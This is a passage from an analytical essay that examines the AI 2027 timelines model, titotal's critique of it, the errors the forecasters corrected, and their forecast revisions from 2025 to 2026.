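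titotal suspected that the intuition came from people. Someone who can be trusted with a one-year project can perhaps be trusted with a ten-year one, but people keep learning while they work. On a very long project, they might read the literature, find a mentor or take another degree. For an AI of the present kind, the equivalent would be training a new model, which takes longer than a few weeks.

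Lifland's later written reply doesn't answer this objection directly, but his comments to Filan partly do. He said he expects the success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AIs get better at long projects. In that case, the 4-to-1 ratio would not hold. An AI that succeeds at 80% of 1,000-year tasks might already succeed at 75% of 10,000-year tasks, and a small improvement would raise that to 80%. He added that this flattening did not seem to have started yet.

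The example is also far beyond the thresholds the forecasters considered most likely, 1.5 months and 10 years. Growth is less extreme in that range, though still fast. Going from one work-year to ten takes about three and a half months, whereas the first tenfold increase, from 15 minutes to two and a half hours, takes more than thirteen months. So the question of what causes the acceleration remains, in a milder form, within the range that determines the forecast.

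titotal further suspected double counting. The model already has a separate part in which AI speeds up AI research. If the reason for expecting shorter doublings is that better AIs will help to build their successors, the model includes that effect twice.

The superexponential curve and the research speedup are separate effects in the equations, so using both isn't double counting. The curve describes how much progress each doubling needs, measured in months at the 2024 rate, and the speedup describes how quickly that progress happens. A doubling might need less progress because planning skills carry over from one long task to another, and the progress might also come sooner because AI writes the code. Lifland's arguments for the curve are all about the first effect. titotal's charge of double counting applies only to someone who finds the curve plausible because they are already imagining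 AI that improves itself, though titotal may be right that some people reason this way.

### Letting the acceleration start later

Lifland changed the curve before titotal's critique appeared. In his May 2025 revision, which went onto the website in June, growth had a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start, a 10% chance of being subexponential, and a 65% chance of starting out exponential and becoming superexponential when the horizon reached a randomly chosen length. The probability of superexponential growth at some point therefore rose from 45% to about 90%, even though the revised model gave later dates overall.

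One possible starting point for superexponential growth was a horizon of 0.045 months, or about seven and a half hours of work. titotal put the chance of drawing it at roughly 15%. With the old central values, the horizon would take 22 months of exponential growth to reach that length and another 45 months to become infinite. This moves the date of an infinite horizon from December 2028 to October 2030. A later starting point delays it further.

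titotal found this version even harder to justify. It could no longer draw on METR's recent speedup, because in these runs growth is still exponential at present. The argument about release delays had failed, and the model handles AI's help with research separately. Only the idea that long tasks need fewer new skills was left, and titotal didn't see why that would produce exponential growth up to a certain point and superexponential growth after it.

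Lifland replied that the idea is much more convincing for long tasks than for short ones. Going from 100 to 1,000 years seems to him much easier than going from one to ten days. He is less sure that going from one to ten weeks is easier than from one to ten days. He admitted that a delayed start might not be the right way to represent this, and said it was what he had come up with for now.

I find the revision easier to defend than titotal did. If progress accelerates because planning skills matter more in long projects, it makes sense for the acceleration to begin when projects get long. The delay also solves much of the problem that the nanosecond test exposed, because an AI with a much shorter horizon has to go through many more ordinary doublings first. But a sudden switch at a random point is a crude way to model a gradual change, and Lifland again relied on judgement to set the probabilities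 of the different starting points.

### Why this formula, and why 45%?

Even if growth is superexponential, it could follow many different curves. titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, leaving out any research speedup. One was the AI 2027 curve with its parameters adjusted to the data, which gave an initial doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also bends upward but never reaches infinity. Both curves have three parameters and fit the past data almost equally well. By 2030 the AI 2027 curve has reached infinity, while quadexp gives a time horizon of a few months. Quadexp reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2031.

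The fitted shrinkage is close enough to 10% that the original choice was not absurd. But the data are not sufficient to determine which of the two curves is right, and the forecast depends on the answer.

Lifland found quadexp less plausible. Because of the argument about superhuman AI, he wants a formula that reaches infinity after a finite amount of progress, and he rules out quadexp because it does not. He also wants the formula to match his sense of how hard each doubling is, but his own formula matches it poorly. Its constant shrinkage is too aggressive for short tasks, where he estimates 7%, and too mild for long ones, where he estimates 30%. He tried other formulas and found none that fitted better and was comparably simple, so he kept the old one for the next model, with a central shrinkage of 8%.

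The mismatch changes the date by about two months at most. If each doubling is 7% easier up to a week or two of work and 30% easier after that, the horizon reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in 35 to 37 months, before any research speedup, compared with 37 on the original curve. His intuitions about difficulty lead to an early date with either formula, so whether they are right matters more than the curve's precise shape.

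When Filan asked why the curve should reach infinity around 2027 rather than, say, 2053, Lifland said it was "very hard to set the shape of the superexponential" and called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the time-horizon method. That comes close to giving up the claim that this formula describes the acceleration, though he still thinks the formula is the best simple approximation to his views.

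The critic titotal also saw no justification for giving the curve a weight of "40%". That was Jurkovic's number, and Lifland's was 45%. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland agrees that his thinking was underdeveloped when he published the forecast, but says he should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. By August 2026 he was giving it about 90%.

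The two percentages measure different things. The original 45% applied only to a curve on which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. The later 90% covers a wide range of reductions, including very small ones. With a 1% reduction, growth is technically superexponential, but ten doublings take 43 months instead of the 45 on an exponential curve. Someone could agree with Lifland's 90% and still think that 45% was far too high for the original curve.

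In *The practical value of flawed models*, an outside commentator recalls trying out the code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Lifland estimated in June 2025 that anyone very confident in ruling out such growth should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but should still put the chance above 10% if they accept the rest of his model.

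I don't think the April write-up justified 45% for this curve. One of its arguments was mistaken, the recent speedup was weak evidence, and its authors had doubts about infinite horizons. The remaining argument was a guess that long tasks need fewer new skills. No measurement supported that guess, and the write-up gave no range for the number it was meant to justify. It was reasonable to give some acceleration a substantial probability, but the write-up should have spread that probability over different strengths and starting points, as Lifland began to do in May.

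## Did the model match past data and its own description?

In 2025, anyone could check whether the forecast's equations reproduced earlier years and whether its code did what the write-up described, though it was too early to check its predictions against 2027. titotal found problems on both counts. Most of the problems were real, but some affected the forecast dates much more than others.

### Running the model backwards

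Nothing in the model's equations is specific to 2025, so the same model started in 2022 should have given the same relative speeds of research. titotal therefore ran the simulation with negative time steps, which forecasters call a backcast.

In the backcast, AI research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times the baseline speed. titotal compared this with Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The two figures conflict because a speed of 1 is supposed to mean research without AI, so a speed below 1 would mean that researchers in 2022 were slower than researchers with no AI.

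In the critique, titotal wrote that a rise from 0.6 to the present 1.1 makes progress 66% faster, but the increase is actually 83%. The 1.1 also covers only algorithmic progress, while the 0.6 comes from a graph of overall speed, which averages algorithms with computing power. The overall speed in 2025 was 1.05, so the like-for-like increase is about 75%.

The mismatch is much larger for algorithmic progress alone, the subject of Jurkovic's estimate. With his central values, the formula puts the rate of algorithmic progress at the start of 2022 at 0.2 to 0.4 times the baseline, depending on the curve. Algorithmic progress would then be three to five times as fast in 2025 as in 2022, so titotal had understated the problem.

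The cause is the exponential formula for research speed. It multiplies the speed by a constant factor for each month of progress, so the speed shrinks towards zero going backward. Setting the present speed to 1.1 didn't make the speed in 2022 equal 1. titotal calculated that the formula could produce both values only if the speed at the arrival of a superhuman coder were 1.17, whereas Jurkovic estimated 5.5.

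A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this exchange took place, suggested a simple repair. Progress would be the sum of a human-driven part, which stays constant, and an AI-driven part, which grows exponentially. Going backward, the AI part then shrinks to almost nothing and the human part remains. In the notation used earlier, with the human part set to 1, this gives

v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

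With Jurkovic's values, v at the start of 2022 is now about 1.004. AI makes algorithmic progress roughly 10% faster in 2025 than in 2022, which is within his range.

Lifland says he meant to use this formula. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to the coding error described earlier. He admits the write-up was too vague to prove what he had intended. But the original code stored each speed with 1 already subtracted, which would have been a strange choice if he had meant to apply growth to the whole speed.

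Lifland then compared the corrected formula with six people's estimates of past speedups, including his own, Kokotajlo's and Jurkovic's. The formula matched the estimates to within their uncertainty. This only checks consistency, since nobody had measured the true values and several of the six had worked on the forecast. The comparison also showed that the model made a smaller mistake by counting some of AI's help twice. Its unit was a month of progress at the 2024 rate, which already included an estimated 3 to 8% speedup from AI, and the model applied the full 1.1 on top of that.

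The same coding error had distorted the model's fit to METR's time horizons. In titotal's backcast, the exponential curve ran fairly close to the measurements and the superexponential curve missed them badly. Correcting the error reverses this. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is a good example. Its measured 80% time horizon is about 2 seconds. With Jurkovic's central values, the two curves give these horizons for mid-2020:

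| Curve | With the error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |

The error made past progress too slow, so going back five years removed too little of it. The exponential curve's doubling time of 4.5 months is much shorter than the 7 months METR found for the whole period, so Lifland expected that curve to fit the early years badly. The error happened to offset this mismatch. He describes the good fit of the corrected superexponential curve as largely luck. Nobody had run the backcast before publication, and he says he would have noticed the error if he had.

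He also found a possible error in the critique. When he reproduced titotal's graph, the exponential curve fitted the data much better than titotal had shown, and the superexponential curve fitted slightly worse.

Lifland gives little weight to the oldest models when judging whether the forecast matches past data, because METR tested them on a different set of very short tasks. He also doubts that GPT-3 has a meaningful 80% time horizon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, goes further in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thinks the superexponential curves describe something that is only about to begin, so he sees little reason to design equations that also fit past data.

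That is a reasonable defence of a curve whose growth rate has recently changed. It doesn't justify the formula for research speed, which gave impossible values for the recent past, and Mowshowitz agreed that this part needed reworking. He asked how much the mismatch would matter. It turned out to make a difference of nine months, which is large enough to justify running a backcast before publishing.

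### The fitted curve that the simulation never used

The second forecasting method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. The write-up fitted a logistic curve that gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for that date. But titotal searched the code and found that it used only date ranges the forecasters had typed in, not RE-Bench data. Jurkovic considered mid to late 2025 most likely, which is before the curve's 80% range. Lifland's most likely date was also about half a year earlier than the curve's, although his wide range gave him a later median.

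titotal originally called this "probably the most clear-cut falsehood in the appendix", believing that the write-up had left out the typed-in dates. It had in fact listed them in a table in the section on RE-Bench, while titotal had been looking at the summary further on. titotal added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still thought the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

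Lifland replied that the forecasters had used the curve but had not taken their dates directly from it. He pointed out that the two forecasters gave different ranges, which they couldn't have done if they had simply used the curve's output. The write-up had also noted that the curve was probably a little too optimistic, because no new record had appeared in the first quarter of 2025. But this is a reason for later dates, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve's. A careful reader could have worked out that the forecasters had adjusted the dates, but not why Jurkovic had moved his earlier. Lifland agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the forecasts did not come only from the curve.

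The curve depended on the forecasters' assumed ceiling of about 2. Data from before a logistic curve starts to level off are little help in predicting where it will. When titotal used an algorithm to choose the ceiling, the resulting curve implied that AI had almost reached its maximum score already, which titotal didn't believe either. The forecasters reported that changing their ceiling didn't affect the forecast much, but they had only tried values between 1.75 and 2.25. These are all above 1.5, the score that counted as saturation, whereas with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach saturation.

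Lifland has the better argument about the ceiling. METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a fit that levels off at around half that can't be right, and ignoring this knowledge would make the forecast worse. But if the date depends so heavily on an assumed ceiling, the fitted curve adds little to the forecasters' judgement. Giving the curve so much space in the write-up was misleading.

titotal also questioned whether the RE-Bench step was needed at all. METR had measured time horizons in the present, so the calculation could start there. Starting it at a later date meant guessing that date, and then guessing the time horizon, the doubling time and the speed of research at that point. Lifland basically agreed. The step was left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon report, and the team had been short of time. He dropped it from the next model.

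Some of these guesses also conflicted with each other. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a doubling time of about 3 months after saturation, even in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential from the beginning. Extending that curve back to early 2025 with Lifland's central values gives a time horizon of about one minute, but the measured value was 15 minutes. Lifland replied that the second method measures AIs against top experts, so a fair comparison would raise the curve about fivefold. He acknowledged that the fit would still be poor.

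The estimate for handling large codebases had a similar problem. It assumed a 3-month doubling time, but in the superexponential runs the doubling time would already have fallen to little more than a month by that point. Lifland said this criticism "might be true". He added that the time-horizon step played a fairly small part in the second method, so a consistent doubling time would not have changed its results much.

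### Six curves and eleven data points

titotal counted at least six parameters in a simplified version of the superexponential curve with research speedups. The full first method had nine, and the second method added about five more. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal's three-parameter "quadexp" curve already fitted them closely.

titotal drew six curves to show how little the data rule out. Each has a plausible story behind it, which in some cases includes a reason for ignoring the older data. titotal didn't endorse any of them or consider them equally likely.

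| Curve | Story behind it | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gently, as it has so far | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
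| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Recent progress runs out and horizons level off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The curves titotal published in June 2025 gave arrival dates for a superhuman coder ranging from about a year later to never. The 10-hour limit in the last curve was arbitrary, as titotal said. Most of the other curves reach a superhuman coder within ten years because they assume that current trends will continue and that time horizons are a good measure of progress towards one.

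Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog. They didn't think it was a reason to stop forecasting, and they wanted more people to write down concrete scenarios. They had run a contest to encourage this, and titotal had entered "Slopworld", a story about a future full of mediocre AI, but said it was not a forecast.

The AI 2027 forecasters agreed that a simpler model is better if all else is equal. But they argued that if a model leaves out an important factor, such as AI's help with research, a forecaster has to allow for it by intuition after running the model, and readers can't see how. titotal answers that the model already leaves out many other factors, including the supply of training data, regulation, investment and the distribution of talented researchers, and that a modeller would also have to know how all of them interact.

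The forecasters set most of the parameters by judgement, and they could not have used METR's data to estimate how fast research will go once a superhuman coder exists. The number of parameters would be more worrying if they had adjusted all of them to fit the 11 points, because a model with that much freedom can match its data perfectly and still have no predictive value. Mowshowitz made roughly this point when he said that many of the parameters were far from free.

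Forecasters who set parameters by judgement may choose values that give the dates they already expect. When a LessWrong commenter raised this concern, Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that having so many parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the results had changed minds on the team. Kokotajlo had moved his median back to 2028, largely because of the model.

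Another reader noticed that, because the model mixes several curves, greater uncertainty about the exponential curve can move the median to an earlier date. In Lifland's version, 45% of the runs are superexponential and tend to finish first, so the median run is roughly among the fastest tenth of the exponential ones. Widening the parameter ranges makes those fastest runs faster still. An early median in this model is therefore not necessarily a sign of confidence.

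### The graph that did not come from the model

Many readers never saw the model, but they saw a graph that they had reason to think depicted it. The graph appeared on the AI 2027 website in a box explaining why the authors forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. It showed METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply through them. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it to show how new AI models compared with the prediction.

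titotal found several mistakes. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 30 minutes, when it was 15. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models in METR's data. The authors said that these horizons were too short to be meaningful, but they had kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds while dropping GPT-3 at 2 seconds, and the curve looked worse with the missing points included. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Alexander had also posted a version that labelled 50% time horizons as 80% ones, which he fixed when titotal told him.

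The curve didn't match its own caption either. On the graph, the doubling from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, and the next took one year, a third less. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasting model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough idea of the model.

Lifland then wrote code to compare the graph with real simulations, using only those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. He concluded that the curve was not representative of the model and apologised in his first public reply. Kokotajlo explained that taking a curve from the model would have been annoying and slow, and that the 15% version had seemed good enough given how uncertain everything was. The higher percentage was a crude way to allow for AI speeding up research, which the simplified curve left out.

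Months later, Lifland found another error. According to the December 2025 reply, the code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, when it should have made each doubling of the horizon itself 15% easier. This probably explains the uneven intervals titotal had measured. The published curve rose faster during 2025 than almost all of the model's runs but reached a similar point at the start of 2027. A corrected curve would have been much closer to typical runs.

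Some LessWrong readers were harsher than titotal. One called the graph deceptive and said it should never have existed. But the errors don't look like an attempt to make the forecast seem more successful. The published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central prediction, so new AI models had to perform better to match it. Lifland argues that the team therefore understated its case when it cited new results as evidence.

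He is right about the direction of this error, though leaving out the two oldest models had the opposite effect and made the fit look better. Whichever way the curve is wrong, a new data point that falls on a hand-made curve is weak evidence about the model. Lifland accepts that the results Alexander and Kokotajlo shared were minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling rather than superexponential growth.

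Lifland still thinks titotal exaggerated the mistake's importance, because the team never said the graph came from the model. But the text beside the graph began by describing the timelines forecast, so it was natural for readers to assume that it did. The team has since corrected the website and published a version of the graph that includes real model runs.

### "Rigorous research" or the "least bad" model?

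titotal's wider complaint was that AI 2027 presented a "shoddy" toy model as "rigorous research". The authors had not used the second phrase. Their website described the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback, and said that predicting superhuman AI was an impossible task. It also advertised "detailed research supporting these predictions", and Kokotajlo called the scenario deeply researched. Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the length of this research as a reason to take the story seriously, and that people could read too much into that.

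The main scenario carried warnings about its uncertainty, but the timelines forecast had no explicit warning. When a LessWrong commenter suggested adding one, Lifland hesitated because he worried that readers outside his community would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he considered it quite informative. He also admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated when other people's forecasts lacked such a warning. He later added a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The original should have included this disclaimer, since readers couldn't judge how much weight to give the dates without knowing how many of the inputs were guesses.

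In June 2025 Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and gave critics such as titotal something specific to correct. Lifland and Kokotajlo challenged others to do better. The commenter replied that a forecast shouldn't be judged only against other forecasts, because the best available model may still be too poor to use.

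Lifland answers more fully in the December 2025 reply that people can't avoid acting on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school gives up a lot now for benefits spread over a whole career. If they refuse to think about speculative technology, they are in effect assuming that it is far away. Lifland agrees with titotal's advice to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but he says it is hard to follow without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to AI researchers who expect advanced AI soon, and these would lead to very different plans.

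This is a good reason to estimate probabilities, and to publish a model while explaining its weaknesses, but it doesn't show that this model improved on its makers' intuitions. Errors or hidden assumptions in a calculation can make a guess worse, and this model had some of both. Anyone basing life decisions on it needed to know about these problems beforehand.

Mowshowitz called the critique excellent but thought titotal had demanded too close a fit to past data. As he saw it, titotal was judging a forecast about people and technology by the standards of physics, where models are far more accurate. He thought modellers need to justify a choice only if it affects the result, and that some objections, such as the one about RE-Bench's ceiling, concerned choices that did not. He also disliked the word "bad" in the title. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027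 Timeline Forecasts*, someone who had helped make many of AI 2027's choices said that AI 2027 had done nothing so crude.

Mowshowitz's test is sensible, but it requires finding out which choices affect the result, and the forecasters hadn't done enough of this before publication. The RE-Bench curve turned out not to matter, because the simulation never used it, but the formula for research speed mattered a good deal. titotal found the error in that formula by running the model in reverse, which didn't require holding it to the standards of physics.

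The authors had offered to pay for this kind of criticism. In their first reply, they awarded titotal the $500 bounty for pointing out mistakes in the graph, the RE-Bench step and the argument about release delays, but said the objections were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later crossed out that claim and wrote that the corrections might plausibly move the median significantly. By December he had found that fixing the problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had identified, together with a few smaller changes of his own, moved the first method's median by more than two years.

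## What did the forecasters revise, and what have later measurements shown?

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They attribute the first change more to fixes to their model than to new evidence about AI.

The forecasters predict dates for two milestones. The first is an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. They initially used the "superhuman coder" for this milestone, and in December 2025 switched to the slightly less demanding "automated coder". The second is strong AGI, which can do virtually everything top humans can. The forecasters don't always revise the two dates by the same amount.

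### Why the coding date moved by up to five years

Lifland's revised model appeared on the AI 2027 website on 8 June 2025. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 and 2028 in April. The model still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40%. titotal thought the revision dealt with some of the objections but not most of them.

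*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that all the corrections to the first method together moved Lifland's median arrival date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model. Like the original, it extrapolates METR's time horizons against "effective compute" instead of time, but it models the growth of effective compute in more detail. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. If investment or hiring slows, effective compute grows more slowly, and so do time horizons. Lifland expects this slowdown because, as he told AXRP, AI companies can't keep buying chips and hiring researchers at their current rates into the 2030s.

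The main milestone in the new model is the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to meet the old requirements for speed and cost. The forecasters also ran the new model for the old milestone, so the two can be compared directly. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the original first method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

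| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power needed to run experiments | 1 year |

The largest change has two parts. First, the forecasters dropped the assumption that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast. In practice, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the same extra effort produces less and less. The forecasters hadn't realised that their equations left this out. Second, they lowered their estimates of how much AI would help along the way. About half of that reduction came from fixing the error that titotal's backcast had exposed, and the rest came from replacing a formula that predicted larger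 early speedups.

The forecasters list this error in the post announcing the new model but don't credit titotal with finding it. They had credited titotal in their *Response*, published earlier the same month, and said there that some of titotal's other points were useful in developing the new model.

Only 0.6 of the five years came from METR's 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Most of the rest came from changes the forecasters could in principle have made in April 2025. That supports titotal's complaint that they had published the model before testing it properly. It is also a reason to be careful with the new dates, since further checking could change them again.

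The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder, but his own forecast is mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His median in April 2025 was 2030, which was also later than the model's at the time, and he now thinks it was the better estimate. He gives a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

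Kokotajlo, by contrast, felt that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that this intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median, which for him was 2029, but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates.

The choice of curve still made a large difference. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But the curve would matter much less if time horizons kept doubling every four months, as they seemed to have been doing recently, because even exponential growth would then produce the automated coder in 2030.

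### The forecasts for strong AGI

During 2025, the forecasters also moved their median dates for strong AGI later, for partly different reasons. The joint essay in Asterisk gives the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen when AI 2027 was published and in November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) adds intermediate medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland, using a very similar definition of AGI.

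| | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | not given | 2033 | not given |

Lifland says he moved his forecast to 2033 because of corrections to the timelines model and because of "downlift", a reference to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. He then moved it to 2035 after early results from the rebuilt model. Kokotajlo said in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

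Lifland adjusts the new model's forecasts, putting the automated coder about a year and a half later and strong AGI about a year and a half earlier. The model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He expects these contributions to shorten the time between the two milestones.

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had been getting earlier for years before the delays of 2025. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which the AI Futures Project roughly translates into a median of 2070. His median was about 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after underestimating progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark,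 and to 2038 by early 2024.

In January 2026, *The Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project objected that the articles compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Several had also attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first.

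### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), the forecasters compared their scenario with actual events. They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" score, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

That number depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The forecasters didn't want computing power to dominate the result, so they scored each category first and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have made the forecast look more accurate, with a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

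The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

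METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by typical runs of the original model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This comparison is the fairer test of the model. The time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website, which is a fair test of what readers had seen.

AI's help with research scored badly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was therefore about the same as their old one for the beginning. The AI Futures Project told a reader that there had been real progress over the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh. Nobody had measured the speedup well at either date, so this part of the grade mostly compares two sets of guesses.

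The forecasters judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. AI agents appeared but struggled to attract wide use as personal assistants, while coding agents grew quickly. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage. It put that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the best American companies were at most about two months apart.

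The forecasters also used the 65% figure to calculate new dates for the rapid takeoff. In the story, it lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would last from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

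This calculation assumes that events are following the scenario's path, only more slowly. The grades can't confirm that, because almost all of them cover the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research. Ordinary progress could match the scenario throughout 2025 without ever leading to the explosive progress it describes for 2027. The forecasters acknowledged that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell whether a takeoff would start the following year.

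### Why the dates moved earlier again

In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier. By then they had lowered their estimate of the current doubling time to 4 to 4.5 months, from 5.5 to 6 months in December 2025.

In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, shortened the forecasts slightly again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They made a larger change to how they estimated when the automated coder would arrive. They wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added that people disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be, which could lead to "vastly different predictions". Fourteen months earlier, titotal had made much the same objection.

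The forecasters added two other methods and gave most weight to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The simple version of the method assumes that the part of the uplift that comes from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 once AI can fully automate coding. The part of the uplift that comes from AI would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the automated coder required an uplift of 32, as in the full model, it would arrive only three or four months later. By contrast, changing the required time horizon had moved the old model's exponential dates by years.

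But the new method depends on the present uplift, which is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo used an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 that gave an average of 4, a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With a present uplift of 1.2 and the same doubling time, the automated coder would arrive in about spring 2029, a year later than in Kokotajlo's central case.

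The doubling time is even less certain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model, was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to 5 months, partly because he respected the judgement of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

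The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The forecasters had to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three himself. He chose them before calculating the results, but the forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his values for it. Halstead thought his own results were too confident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder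 by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

In August, the forecasters assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down, for example. They had not made this assumption consistently before, so a small difference between an August date and an earlier one may not mean they changed their minds about the technology.

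The same update raised the scenario's grade to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But some of the improvement may come from the forecasters' choice of which predictions to grade. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a badly wrong one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025.

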